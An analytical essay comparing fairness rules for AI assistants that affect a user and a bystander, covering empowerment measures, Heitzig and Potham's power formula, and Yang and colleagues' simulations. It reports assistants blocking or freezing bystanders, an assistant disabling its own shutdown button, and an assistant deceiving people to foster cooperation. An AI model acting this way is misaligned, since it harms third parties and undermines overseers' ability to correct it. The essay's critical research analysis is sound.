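This version is maximin when Δ is zero and the sum when Δ is very large. In the office example, the choice is Policy 2 for Δ below 1.4 bits, Policy 4 up to 2.7, Policy 3 up to 4.8 and Policy 1 above that. I think this version suits an assistant better, because it limits how far the user can get ahead at the bystander's expense. But once the manager is more than Δ ahead, further gains for the manager don't count, even when the colleague loses nothing. It therefore needs a tie-breaker, as maximin does.

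### Bits that count for less and less

Heitzig and Potham derive a rule for assistants from axioms. They write I for one person's power, which they measure by the range of goals the person could attain, and combine several people's power as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξIᵢ).

Each person contributes a penalty of 2^(−ξI), which is large when they have little power and close to zero when they have a lot. The assistant tries to make the total penalty small. The parameter ξ determines how quickly the penalty falls as power increases, and at ξ = 1 each extra bit of power halves it. The outer logarithm only converts the result back into bits and doesn't affect which policy the assistant chooses.

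This is alpha-fairness applied to a person's effective number of options, with α = 1 + ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the ranking approaches that of the sum of bits, and as ξ grows the rule approaches maximin.

The axioms include these:

- *Anonymity.* It doesn't matter who has which amount of power. Swapping the manager's and the colleague's figures would leave P unchanged, so the assistant can't give its own user priority.
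- *Independence.* People whom a choice doesn't affect have no influence on it.
- *Disempowerment focus.* Adding an all-powerful person to the group changes nothing.
- *Delay invariance.* If everyone's chances of reaching their goals shrink by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. Power is logarithmic, so this amounts to subtracting the same number of bits from everyone.
- *Inequality aversion.* Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as the first doesn't end up with less than the second.
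- *Limited trade-off.* Some losses to one person are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them.

Adding delay invariance to the more basic axioms leaves three possible forms: the plain sum of bits, a rule that favours concentrating power, and the formula above. The sum fails the axiom requiring inequality aversion, because moving a bit from one person to another doesn't change it. It also fails the axiom limiting trade-offs, because a large enough gain to the manager could outweigh any loss to the colleague. Heitzig and Potham need only one of these two axioms to exclude the sum, and could do without both, because adding an all-powerful person would send the sum to infinity, which disempowerment focus forbids.

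A utilitarian will therefore reject disempowerment focus, with some reason. The assistant needn't worry about someone who has everything, but it doesn't follow that their power has no value. Heitzig and Potham say they chose strong aversion to inequality because disempowerment is their main worry. The axioms show what follows from that worry but don't give a utilitarian an independent reason to share it.

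### What the axioms leave open

The axioms require only that ξ be greater than zero. If we use the office figures for I, the choice depends heavily on the value:

| ξ | Choice | Weight of a small gain at 1 bit, relative to 6 bits | Loss that no gain to an equal can offset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | Policy 1 | 1.2 times | 20 bits |
| 0.25 | Policy 3 | 2.4 times | 4 bits |
| 0.5 | Policy 4 | 5.7 times | 2 bits |
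| 1 | Policy 2 | 32 times | 1 bit |

The axioms allow all four values, and so all four policies, including Policy 1, which leaves the colleague with less than the idle assistant does. The formula has no reference policy, so it doesn't guarantee anyone an outcome at least as good as before.

The last column shows why limited trade-off is a weak requirement. When two people are equally powerful, the most either can gain is the removal of their remaining penalty. A loss to the other person outweighs that gain if it at least doubles their penalty, which takes a loss of 1/ξ bits. At ξ = 0.05 the axiom holds, but it guarantees protection only against losses of 20 bits or more, a fall from about a million options to one. The axiom requires such a loss to exist but doesn't limit how large it can be.

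Heitzig and Potham (2025) presented an earlier, stricter version of the theory in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They required ξ to be at least 1, and used exactly 1, to protect a person's last choice between two options. Only the last of the four values meets that minimum. They also calculated that, with ξ = 1 and people who have many options, giving two more options to someone with k of them, or five more to someone with 2k, makes up for taking one from another person with k.

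Even the protection of a person's last choice weakens as the group grows. The 2026 paper proves that gains to k other people who start with 1 bit each can't offset one person's fall from 1 bit to zero if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. At ξ = 1, this guarantee covers only one other person. With two others, the assistant may take away somebody's last choice if doing so raises both of the others from two options to more than four. To protect one person against a hundred such colleagues, ξ would have to be about 6.7, and the rule would then be close to maximin in many everyday choices.

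Because the rule uses levels, control that people have elsewhere can affect its choice. If the colleague had a private meeting room worth one extra bit, the choice at ξ = 0.5 would change from Policy 4 to Policy 3. The choices under the relative rule and the Nash product wouldn't change, because the extra bit raises the colleague's reference value too.

Putting ordinary empowerment into the formula creates a practical difficulty. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared measures of empowerment and individual power in simulated random environments. The scores were correlated, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time. The office figures therefore illustrate how the formula weighs people, but a real assistant using the original measure might rank the policies differently.

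### Adding up over time and risk

An assistant affects people for more than one moment, and it can't be sure what will happen. Heitzig and Potham first combine all the people at each moment into P, then combine the moments, and finally the possible futures:

L = −log₂ 𝔼[ (Σ γᵘ 2^(−ηPᵤ))^ρ ].

Here Pᵤ is the group's power u steps from now, and γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The parameter η sets how strongly the assistant avoids periods of low power, and ρ how strongly it avoids uncertain outcomes. With ρ = 1, the assistant can calculate L step by step, which is much easier in practice.

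The axioms constrain the treatment of time and risk less than the treatment of people. For both time and risk, they allow a rule that is averse to variation, neutral to it, or in favour of it. Heitzig and Potham choose the averse rule because they want power to be steady and predictable, which is a reasonable preference but not one the axioms require.

It also matters whether the assistant averages over time before or after it compares people. Suppose the two employees swap roles every week, so that under Policy 1 each has 6 bits one week and 1 bit the next. At ξ = 1, the group's power is about 0.96 bits every week, compared with 2 bits under Policy 2. The assistant rejects Policy 1 because each week is unequal, even though the inequality evens out over two weeks. If it averaged each person's weeks first, both would have 3.5 bits under Policy 1 and 3 under Policy 2, and it would choose Policy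 1.

Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that combines each person's power over their lifetime first, then combines the results across people. They note that this order is more popular in welfare philosophy. Their reasons for combining across people first are mostly practical. For instance, it gives a figure for humanity's power at any given moment and makes it easier to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. For an office where people take turns, I think the alternative is fairer, provided the turns really happen.

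The same formula could also limit an ordinary assistant, which could then help its user in any way that didn't reduce the group's long-term power. This would protect the group as a whole but not each member, because one person's gain could offset another's loss.

### What an assistant using the formula might do

Heitzig and Potham give only one example of dividing something between people, in which the assistant has a fixed amount of resources to share. It will usually split them equally between two people, unless power rises so steeply with resources that half the amount is nearly useless. Suppose m units give a person m² bits of power, and ξ = 1. With one unit to share, the assistant gives it all to one person, because half a unit each would give them only a quarter of a bit. With two units, it gives one to each. The same assistant can therefore look egalitarian in one office and favour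 one person in another, depending on what people can do with a partial share.

They prove most of their other results for one person at a time:

- If too many options lead the person to make mistakes, the assistant offers a limited menu.
- If the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and is patient, it asks for confirmation once before it obeys.
- It commits itself in advance to how it will respond, because people can plan better when they know.
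- It usually lets the person pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, since losing its help for good would reduce the person's power.

The last result should worry anyone who wants people to have the final say over an assistant. It also shows that an objective based on people's power can still justify taking a particular power away from them.

Heitzig and Potham point out that an assistant serving several people might also mislead them about each other when false beliefs would help them cooperate. In the office, it might tell the manager and the colleague that the other isn't making defensive bookings when both are. If both then stopped, the calendar would clear and both would gain control. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for such deception, because the formula doesn't rule it out.

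The evidence for all this is thin. In the 2025 experiment, Heitzig and Potham put a simulated robot and one person in a small grid world with a locked door between the person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way without being told the goal. This supports the measure of individual power, but an experiment with only one person can't test how to combine that measure across several people. The August 2026 paper announces a companion paper with empirical tests, but a search did not find it.

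## Can losses of control be compared between persons?

The rules so far count a bit of control equally whether the manager or the colleague has it. But they rely on different comparisons, so doubts about whether we can compare one person's losses with another's are a stronger objection to some rules than to others.

### What each rule has to compare

Numbers for people's welfare mix real information with accidents of measurement, much as the same length can be 10 inches or 25.4 centimetres. In 1970, Sen proposed a way to separate the two. We first state which changes to the numbers leave the information the same, and then require a rule to give the same answer before and after any such change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out three kinds of comparison that the numbers might support:

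- *Levels.* The manager has at least as much as the colleague.
- *Units.* The manager gains twice as much from one change as the colleague gains from another.
- *Zeros.* Somebody is above or below a fixed line, such as a poverty line.

If losses can't be compared between people, hardly any rule for ranking options is left. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) show this in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, starting from Kenneth Arrow's theorem about ranking three or more options for a group. An option that is better for someone and worse for nobody must rank higher, and the ranking of any two options must not depend on a third. Without comparisons between people, the only rules that always meet these conditions are dictatorships, which follow one person's preferences whatever the others want. An assistant that serves only its user, on the grounds that it can't weigh the user's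 losses against anyone else's, is following such a rule.

D'Aspremont and Gevers require that people's names make no difference, and allow one kind of comparison at a time. If only gains can be compared between people, the rule must be the utilitarian sum. If only levels can be compared, it must be leximin, given two further mild conditions. The welfare of people whom a choice doesn't affect must have no influence on it, and the rule must not be leximin's reverse, which always favors the better-off. The sum also meets both conditions, so the two rules differ only in whether they use comparisons of gains or of levels.

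These results don't cover minimax regret or relative improvement, because adding a third option can change how either rule ranks the other two, as Policy 5 did. Minimax regret requires the same information as the sum, because one bit has to count the same for everyone. Relative improvement requires only each person's reference value and ideal value, which it treats as 0% and 100%, so it can work where Arrow's conditions would allow only dictatorship. It still assumes that half of one person's possible improvement matters as much as half of another's, which no measurement can establish.

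| Rule | What it compares between people | What can't change its choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian sum | Gains and losses | Adding a constant to one person's figures |
| Maximin, leximin | Levels | Any order-preserving rescaling applied to everyone alike |
| Minimax regret | Distances from each person's ideal | Adding a constant to one person's figures |
| Relative improvement | Shares of each person's possible improvement | Adding a constant to one person's figures, or multiplying them |

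The rules with an adjustable aversion to inequality need more information than any of these. Alpha-fairness needs an agreed zero, because adding the same amount to everyone's figures can change the result, and Heitzig and Potham's aggregate needs a fixed unit, since the result can change if everyone's figures double. Bits provide both the zero and the unit.

A designer who counts bits can therefore compare levels as well as gains, and can't defend maximin merely by saying that it needs less information than the sum. As d'Aspremont and Gevers remark, maximin has no such advantage once we allow any comparisons between people.

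### Doubling the colleague's bits

Suppose the colleague's bits double under every policy and under the idle assistant, while the manager's stay the same.

| Policy | Level | Total | Lower level | Largest regret | Smaller share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (6, 2) | 8 | 2 | 4 | −33% |
| 2 | (3, 6) | **9** | 3 | 3 | 25% |
| 3 | (5, 3.6) | 8.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 20% |
| 4 | (4, 4.6) | 8.6 | **4** | **2** | **50%** |

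Doubling the colleague's gains changes the policy chosen under the sum from Policy 1 to Policy 2, under maximin from Policy 2 to Policy 4, and under minimax regret from Policy 3 to Policy 4. The choice under relative improvement stays at Policy 4, because the most the colleague could gain also doubles.

Larger figures make the colleague's gains worth more to the sum and their losses worse for minimax regret, so both rules favour policies that are better for the colleague. Under maximin, the same figures make the colleague appear to need less help, so the chosen policy is worse for them. An assistant that overstates a person's control can therefore favour them under the sum and neglect them under maximin. If it understates their control, the errors are reversed.

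Changing the scale for everyone can also change which policy a rule selects. If we count options instead of bits, the manager has 64 options under Policy 1 and 32 under Policy 3, so the manager's regret under Policy 3 is 32 options. The colleague's regret under Policy 1 is 6 options, so minimax regret switches to Policy 1. Maximin still selects Policy 2. Relative improvement still selects Policy 4, although with other numbers it might switch.

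Whether a rule should respond to a change in the figures depends on why they changed. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, criticise Sen's framework for failing to distinguish a real change in people's well-being from a change in the scale that measures it. If the colleague really has twice as much control, that seems relevant to how the assistant should treat them. If only the measure has changed, the choice of measure shouldn't determine who gets the rooms. Relative improvement ignores the doubling in both cases, which protects it from bad measurements but also means it misses some real differences.

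### How a model fixes a person's bits

Ordinary modelling choices can have an effect similar to doubling one person's figures, which nobody is likely to do on purpose. One such choice is the horizon, the number of moves ahead the assistant looks. The person in the open field and the person in the middle of the tiny room, which is three cells by three, each have 2 bits over one move. Over three moves, the first has 4 bits and the second has about 3.2. So even though the assistant uses the same horizon for both people, its choice of horizon determines whether they look equal.

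The set of actions also matters, because a person with n possible actions at each of h steps can have at most h × log₂ n bits. Over three steps, the limit is 6 bits for someone with four actions and 3 bits for someone with two.

Finally, bits depend on which differences between states the model records. Someone who can choose among four desks has 2 bits of control. If the model also records which of four directions they face, they have 4 bits, though they can do nothing new. A model based on a shared calendar that records meetings to the quarter-hour but laboratory work only as "busy" will assign more bits to people who hold meetings than to people who work in the laboratory.

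A single published figure can depend on all three choices. The formal definition in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) covers the influence of a person's next three actions on the state that follows, but the estimation procedure is narrower. The simulated person takes one chosen action, then everybody moves at random for the other two steps, and the program records the cell where the person ends up. It thus measures how much the first action affects the person's own position. Opening a door for a friend would not count unless it changed where the person who opened it ended up.

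These choices matter most for people who have few actions available, including many people with disabilities. Suppose two people are completely blocked and the assistant can free only one of them. If every sequence of actions leads somewhere different, freeing the person with four actions per step creates 6 bits over three steps, and freeing the person with two creates 3. Maximising the sum means freeing the first person, who already has more actions available. Minimax regret gives the same result, because that person loses more by staying blocked. Maximin ranks the two options equally, since one person has zero bits either way, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of the first person. Only relative improvement gives the two people equal claims. Sen made a related complaint about utilitarianism in the 1970s. If a disability halves the benefit a person gets from any income, maximising total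 benefit means giving that person less income.

Comparisons can also go wrong when the assistant has a wrong model of what a person can do. If it assumes that a wheelchair user can take the stairs, it counts rooms they can't reach among their options, and maximin may then treat them as well off and give priority to someone else. The risk is greater for bystanders, whom the assistant usually knows less well than its user. Yang and colleagues warn that adding bystanders to an assistant's objective may require it to know more about each one's possible actions than is realistic.

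### Are more options better for people?

Even an accurate count of bits may not measure what matters to people, but control is at least easier to compare than pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no one can experience another person's pleasure, while an outsider can check what resources people have or what they manage to do.

But empowerment counts options that nobody wants. A choice among eight rooms without chairs counts as 3 bits, the same as a choice among eight good rooms. Empowerment also counts influence that is too unreliable to be useful. Suppose one button sends you to room A or B with equal chances, and another sends you to C or D. Your empowerment is 1 bit, although you can't be sure of reaching any particular room.

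Both versions of the measure also leave out how well people choose among their options. Heitzig and Potham object that a purely information-theoretic measure has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, which they consider a key part of power.

### Counting the goals a person could attain

Their alternative starts from possible goals. A goal is a set of states in which the person would count as having succeeded. The assistant doesn't try to guess which goal the person actually has. For each possible goal g, it calculates how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried:

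C_g(s) = 1 if the current state s already satisfies g,

C_g(s) = γ 𝔼[C_g(s′)] if it doesn't and the process continues,

and zero if the process has ended without success. Here s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes late success count for less. C_g(s) is thus a discounted chance of success, and it takes account of the person's mistakes and of what other people are likely to do. The person's power is

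I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals and ζ is greater than 1.

If a person can attain any one of k goals for certain, this measure gives log₂ k bits, as empowerment does. The exponent ζ matters when success is uncertain. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, so a goal with an even chance of success contributes a quarter as much as a certain one. With the two buttons, the person has a 50% chance of reaching whichever of the four rooms they choose. If we ignore discounting, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, so the person has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

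Their main argument for ζ = 2 is symmetry. Suppose one of four things will happen. A person who decides which one has 2 bits of power. If chance decides and the person has no influence, the formula with ζ = 2 gives −2 bits, which is the same amount with the opposite sign. The symmetry is elegant, but it doesn't show that people mind unreliability to exactly that degree.

The measure draws on Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they can do and be. Two employees may have the same right to book every room, but if one of them can't get up the stairs, they don't have the same capability. Sen was concerned with capabilities that people have reason to value, whereas Heitzig and Potham count all possible goals alike, partly because the important ones are hard to list and an assistant would need a deep understanding of the world to apply such a list.

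They prove a connection with empowerment for a single choice by someone who makes no mistakes, with each outcome treated as a goal. At ζ = 1, the person's power is at least as large as their empowerment. For larger ζ, it is at least as large as a version of empowerment with a penalty for unpredictable results:

max [I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) H(S′ | A)],

where I(A; S′) is the mutual information from before. If you choose between two rooms and the assistant mishears one order in ten, your empowerment is 0.53 bits, while the new measure gives 0.85 bits at ζ = 1 and 0.70 at ζ = 2.

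This link is fairly weak, because one measure can always be at least as large as another and still rank policies differently. For a series of choices, which is what most assistants deal with, Heitzig and Potham only conjecture a similar result. The inequality can also fail when people make mistakes. Someone with 16 options who picks the right one three times in four has log₂(16 × 0.75²), or about 3.2 bits, compared with an empowerment of 4 bits.

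That example shows why the new measure is more realistic, and also how it could go wrong. If an assistant wrongly assumes that someone is confused or careless, it will underestimate their power. If it uses the sum, it may then conclude that giving them more options isn't worth much.

The exponent can also work against people with unusual goals. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of attaining a common goal and a 40% chance of attaining a rare one. Changing these to 80% and 20% raises the sum of squares from 0.52 to 0.68, so the assistant counts it as an improvement, even though it halves the chance of success for someone who cares only about the rare goal.

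The measure also doesn't solve the problem of options nobody wants, since it counts every goal equally. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant could give more weight to goals it believes people have, though that would bring back the guessing they set out to avoid. They also acknowledge that the result depends on how finely the designer divides up the goals. To address this, they consider making every state a goal, but then the result depends on how the states are described, sometimes in odd ways. For example, a free choice among eight rooms is worth 3 bits. If the model also records whether it is raining, and rain is as likely as not, there are 16 outcomes and the person can reach any chosen one with a 50% chance. At ζ = 2 they then have only 2 bits, although their empowerment would still be 3 bits.

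### What people mean by power

Okoroafor, Saxe and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering an Intuitive Psychology of Power*, studied how people recognise power in others. In three experiments, they asked which of two players had more power, using 30 economic games, and compared the answers with three formal models:

- the difference in the resources each player could expect to receive;
- the difference in how much each controlled the other's resources;
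- the difference in how many options each could choose from.

A combination of the first and third models predicted people's judgements best. This supports counting options but suggests that a count alone leaves something out. Under Policy 2, for example, the manager and the colleague each have 3 bits. If the manager's options are all good meeting times and the colleague's are all on Friday evening, most people would presumably say the manager has more power.

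Heitzig and Potham's measure doesn't fully fill this gap, because it is based on how likely people are to attain possible goals, not on how much they can expect to receive. The experiments also don't settle the moral comparison, since people who agree on who has more power can still disagree on whose loss of power is worse.

### Gains and shortfalls can point in opposite directions

A designer who has chosen a measure must also choose a baseline. Policy 4 seems to favour the manager if we compare gains over the idle assistant, but the colleague if we compare regrets.

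This conflict is unavoidable when people differ in how much they could gain, as Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, proved for groups of people. Let I be a group's average improvement over the baseline, R its average regret, and G the average distance from baseline to ideal. Since improvement and regret add up to that distance, for groups A and B

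I_A + R_A = G_A and I_B + R_B = G_B,

and therefore (I_A − I_B) + (R_A − R_B) = G_A − G_B.

If both groups have the same improvement and the same regret, the left side is zero, so their average potential gains must be equal.

In the office, the right side is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 bits, so the two measures disagree about any policy under which the manager's improvement exceeds the colleague's by less than 2.5 bits. Under Policy 4 the gap is 1.2 bits, so the measures disagree. Under Policy 3 it is 2.7 bits, and the manager does better on both measures. Whenever the measures disagree, the person who had more to gain does better on improvement and worse on regret.

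Improvement and regret can conflict as measures of fairness even when everyone is treated the same. Mashiat and colleagues simulated two groups, one with more to gain on average, and assigned services to people at random. The group with more to gain did better than the other when measured by improvement, but worse when measured by regret.

They found the same pattern in records of 3,375 homeless households that had received transitional housing, rapid rehousing or a place in an emergency shelter. A statistical model estimated each household's chance of not returning to homeless services within two years under each option. The baseline was the household's least beneficial service, and the ideal was its most beneficial. The estimated chances under these two services differed by an average of 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 points for those with children. The actual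 assignments favoured households without children by 1.3 points when measured by improvement over the baseline, but favoured households with children by 1.6 points when measured by regret, the shortfall from the ideal. These gaps add up to 2.9 points, close to the 3 points expected from the theorem using the rounded averages.

The comparison between households with and without a disability also reversed depending on the measure. Households with a disability had more to gain from the right service, so they looked favoured when measured by improvement and neglected when measured by regret. The figures are predictions, since each household received only one of the services, but the disagreement between the measures doesn't depend on how accurate the predictions are.

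Neither measure is always better. A disabled household's larger potential gain reflects a need, so regret should include the gain the household missed, but the manager has no such claim to nearly every room.

Relative improvement avoids the conflict because the share of the possible improvement that a person gets and the share they miss always add up to 100%. But it still depends on the choice of baseline. If the office used each person's worst outcome under the four policies as the baseline, as Mashiat and colleagues do with services, the manager's range would run from 3 to 6 bits and the colleague's from 1 to 3. The smaller of the two people's shares would then be 0%, 0%, 40% and 33% under Policies 1 to 4, and the rule would pick Policy 3.

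Tying the scale to each person's best and worst outcomes creates another problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that doing this with desires runs into expensive tastes and adaptive preferences, where people have learned to want little because they expect little. Something similar can happen with control if, for example, a wheelchair user is in a building without a lift. No assistant can get them to the upper floors, so their ideal value covers only the ground floor. An assistant that opens every door on that floor gives them 100% of their possible improvement.

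## What happens to a bystander when an assistant serves one user

The office figures are invented, so they can't show how often an assistant that serves one person would take control away from someone else. Yang and colleagues studied this question in simulations. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, a short conference abstract (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), reported that helping one person could disempower another, and that extended versions of empowerment avoided the harm. The full paper, which first appeared on 6 November 2025, reported more cautiously that its modified objective protected the bystander but made the assistant less helpful to the user. A later revision, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a theorem and tested many more layouts.

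### An assistant trained for one person

Each simulation places a user, a bystander, an assistant and movable boxes on a small grid, which is five squares by five in the revision. The user and the bystander each have a goal square and earn a reward of 1 for reaching it. Neither person's reward depends on the other's, so any conflict between them comes from sharing the space.

In training, the simulated people first learn to reach their goals by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward, while the assistant moves at random. Yang and colleagues then fix both people's behaviour and train the assistant, which can't observe anyone's goal and is rewarded for the user's empowerment over three steps. The revision also trains assistants that infer the user's goal and help them reach it. Neither kind of assistant's objective includes the bystander's control.

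The bystander counts as disempowered if they have less control than they would with an assistant that acts at random. When the November paper compares many layouts, it instead counts the bystander as disempowered if the user's empowerment rises during training while the bystander's falls. An untrained assistant acts more or less at random, so the two tests should usually give the same result.

### How the bystander loses control

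The November paper covers four hand-built worlds that differ in what the assistant can do. In the first, it can push and pull the boxes next to it. The user starts trapped in a corner, and the bystander is in a narrow hallway. The assistant learns to push a box that then blocks the hallway, and never pulls it back. Yang and colleagues point out that the assistant would have helped the user just as much by moving aside.

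In the second world the assistant can push boxes but not pull them, so it can't undo some of its moves. It helps the user less than before but disempowers the bystander about as much. Taking abilities away from an assistant can therefore make it less useful without making it safer for other people.

The assistant in the third world has no body and can move any box on the grid by one square. It can't stand in anyone's way, but the bystander still loses control. In the fourth world, it can also freeze the bystander for four steps. It froze the bystander more often as training went on, and more freezing was associated with more empowerment for the user and less for the bystander. Nobody had rewarded it for harming the bystander. Presumably a person who can't move is less likely to get in the user's way.

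The revision adds cases in which the assistant leaves a trapped bystander where they are. Whether this is a harm depends on the reference policy. The bystander is worse off than with a random assistant, which would sometimes free them by accident, but no worse off than with an idle one. Some of the disempowerment in these experiments may therefore be a failure to help, which many people would judge less harshly than blocking a hallway.

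### How often it happens

For the November paper, Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of the first world by moving the goals and a key. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there.

These figures show that the effect doesn't depend much on what the two people want, but not how common it is, because all 110 variations had the same walls, boxes and starting positions. Yang and colleagues designed that layout to produce the effect, and they say disempowerment requires a bottleneck such as the hallway.

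The revision tests 100 generated layouts in each of four conditions, which gives a better idea of how often an assistant disempowers the bystander. An assistant trained on the user's empowerment did so in 43%, 56%, 31% and 27% of layouts, and one trained on the user's inferred goal did so in 49%, 61%, 58% and 96%. The rates for the empowerment-trained assistant are well below the 106 out of 110 in the hand-built world, but still substantial.

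Goal inference did worse in all four conditions. With 100 layouts per condition, the gaps of 5 and 6 points in the first two could be due to chance, but the gaps of 27 and 69 points in the other two are too large for that. Empowerment is therefore not the source of the problem, and returning to assistants that guess what the user wants would not solve it, because they ignore the bystander too.

### What the theorem adds

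The theorem in the revision says that disempowerment arises when an assistant systematically chooses actions that increase the user's empowerment at the bystander's expense. We can express the idea in symbols by comparing single actions with the reference policy. Let Δ_B(s, a) be the change in the bystander's total future empowerment if the assistant takes action a in state s and then returns to the reference policy, compared with following that policy throughout. Let Δ_U(s, a) be the same quantity for the user. A trade-off action is one with

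Δ_U(s, a) > 0 and Δ_B(s, a) < 0.

If we treat each person's empowerment as a fixed function of the state, the bystander's overall change is the discounted sum of these effects over everything the assistant does:

E_B(π) − E_B(π_ref) = 𝔼[ Σ γᵗ Δ_B(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the average is over what happens when the assistant follows π. If the losses from trade-off actions outweigh whatever the bystander gains from the assistant's other actions, the right side is negative and the assistant has disempowered the bystander. Suppose each trade-off action costs the bystander 0.2 bits and every other action gives them 0.1. Ignoring discounting, they end up worse off once more than a third of the actions are trade-offs.

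The conclusion that the bystander loses control mostly follows from the assumption that the assistant keeps reducing that control without making up for it. An assistant would do this because of its objective. If it maximises only the user's empowerment, it will take any gain for the user, however small, and however much others lose. In the office, it would choose Policy 1, which gives (6, 1), over a policy that gave (5.99, 3). How often it faces such a choice depends on the environment, and we can find that out only by experiment.

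### Adding the bystander to the objective

Yang and colleagues also trained assistants on joint empowerment in the 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had done harm. They had expected this to fail, but it largely worked. According to the main text, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the other 48%.

The paper's appendix reverses these shares, listing 51 layouts (48%) in which the bystander's empowerment rose and 55 (52%) in which it didn't. The changes were small. On average, the bystander had 2.08% more empowerment than with a random assistant in the first group and 0.59% less in the second, and the second difference could be due to chance. The first group's gain is expected, because Yang and colleagues sorted the layouts by whether the bystander had gained. The more informative result is that across all layouts, the bystander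 had significantly more empowerment under the joint objective than under the user-only one.

The user's reward fell significantly across the 106 layouts, and the bystander's rose. In the original hand-built layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues nevertheless doubt that joint empowerment is a good objective for an assistant whose job is to help the user.

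That doubt is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that the user has to lose much for a bystander to be protected. Even after the bystander is safe, an assistant that maximises the sum keeps giving up the user's control whenever the bystander gains more than the user loses. In the hallway, stepping aside would have protected the bystander with no loss to the user, and an assistant that was only forbidden to cause harm could have stopped there.

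Maximizing the sum can also protect people too little, as in the office, where it selects Policy 1. Joint empowerment did well in the grids because blocking the bystander hurt them more than it helped the user, but that won't necessarily be true elsewhere.

All these results come from small grids with one bystander and simulated people whose behaviour is fixed while the assistant learns. A real colleague might make defensive bookings or complain, and a considerate manager might tell the assistant to release a room. The simulations leave out how people protect themselves or retaliate, so the harm in a real office could be smaller or larger than these results suggest.

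### No test of minimax regret

A search for experiments that train an assistant on minimax regret over persons found none. Two lines of work come fairly close.

*Leave No One Undermined* (2025) considers a planner who decides which groups should receive a treatment. The planner raises each group's regret to a power before averaging, much as in Yu's family of rules, so that large regrets count for more. The paper also warns against measuring regret for groups that are too broad. If a treatment helps most members of a group, treating everyone in it can give the group zero regret even when the treatment badly hurts some of them. An assistant that counted all bystanders as a single person could likewise overlook one colleague's loss because the others gained.

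*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) defines "altruistic regret", which measures how far an AI's partner falls short of a good joint outcome. The AI minimises the expected regret over the partners it might meet, rather than the largest regret among the people it affects at once. The standard of comparison also differs, because where there are several efficient solutions, the definition uses the one that is worst for the partner. If we took the four office policies as the efficient solutions, the colleague's standard would be the 1 bit they get under Policy 1, so no policy could leave them with any regret.

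### Three ways to treat the user

So far the user and the bystander have mostly had equal standing. But the assistant exists to help the user, which may give the user a prior claim. There are at least three ways to treat them:

| Position | What the assistant maximises | Choice in the office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal standing | E_U + E_B | Policy 1 |
| A weight on the bystander | E_U + wE_B | Policy 1 for any w below 1.25 |
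| The user first, without disempowerment | E_U, subject to E_B(π) ≥ E_B(π_ref) | Policy 3 |

The utilitarian sum gives everyone equal standing by ignoring who the user is, and so do maximin, minimax regret and the formula that Heitzig and Potham propose. But the colleague gets less under the sum than under a rule that explicitly puts the manager first.

The simplest way to express the user's prior claim is to give the bystander a weight below 1. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) tested such weights in *Be Considerate*. Their simulated agents had tasks of their own, so the acting agent's reward takes the place of the user's. In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a locked factory that had only one key. After finishing, the first agent could put the key back or leave with it.

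| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| About 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key leaves the first agent worse off by 1 and the second better off by 90, so the first agent returns it if it gives the second's outcome any weight above 1/90. With a weight above 1, the first agent also waits while the second uses the key first, which leaves the first worse off by another 8 and the second better off by the same amount.

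A small weight thus prevents harm that does the user little good, like the blocked hallway, but doesn't help when the user gains a lot. In the office, the colleague's bits would have to count at least 1.25 times as much as the manager's to rule out Policy 1, so no weight that favours the manager protects the colleague.

Giving a bystander a large weight also has drawbacks. In another example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the shortest path to an exit runs through someone's garden. An agent that gives the owner no weight walks through the garden, and one that gives the owner a weight of 1 goes round it. With a weight of 10, the agent spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too.

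### A floor for the bystander

The third position sets a floor on each bystander's control instead of a weight. The assistant chooses the best policy for the user among those that leave no bystander with less control than under the reference policy. In the office, the colleague's floor is 1.5 bits, which excludes Policy 1. Of the remaining policies, Policy 3 is best for the manager.

An assistant that follows minimax regret would also choose Policy 3, but the two rules agree only by coincidence. Suppose another policy gave (5.4, 1.5). An assistant that follows the floor would switch to it, because the manager gains and the colleague is no worse off than with the idle assistant, which is all the floor guarantees. An assistant that follows minimax regret would keep Policy 3, because the new policy leaves the colleague with a regret of 1.5 bits.

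If the floor applies only on average, an assistant that can randomise can do still more for the manager. It could choose Policy 1 with probability 37.5% and Policy 3 otherwise, which gives the colleague exactly 1.5 bits on average and the manager about 5.4. But the colleague would be below the floor in three weeks out of eight. A designer who wants to protect the colleague should apply the floor to each outcome, at least when later weeks can't make up for a bad one.

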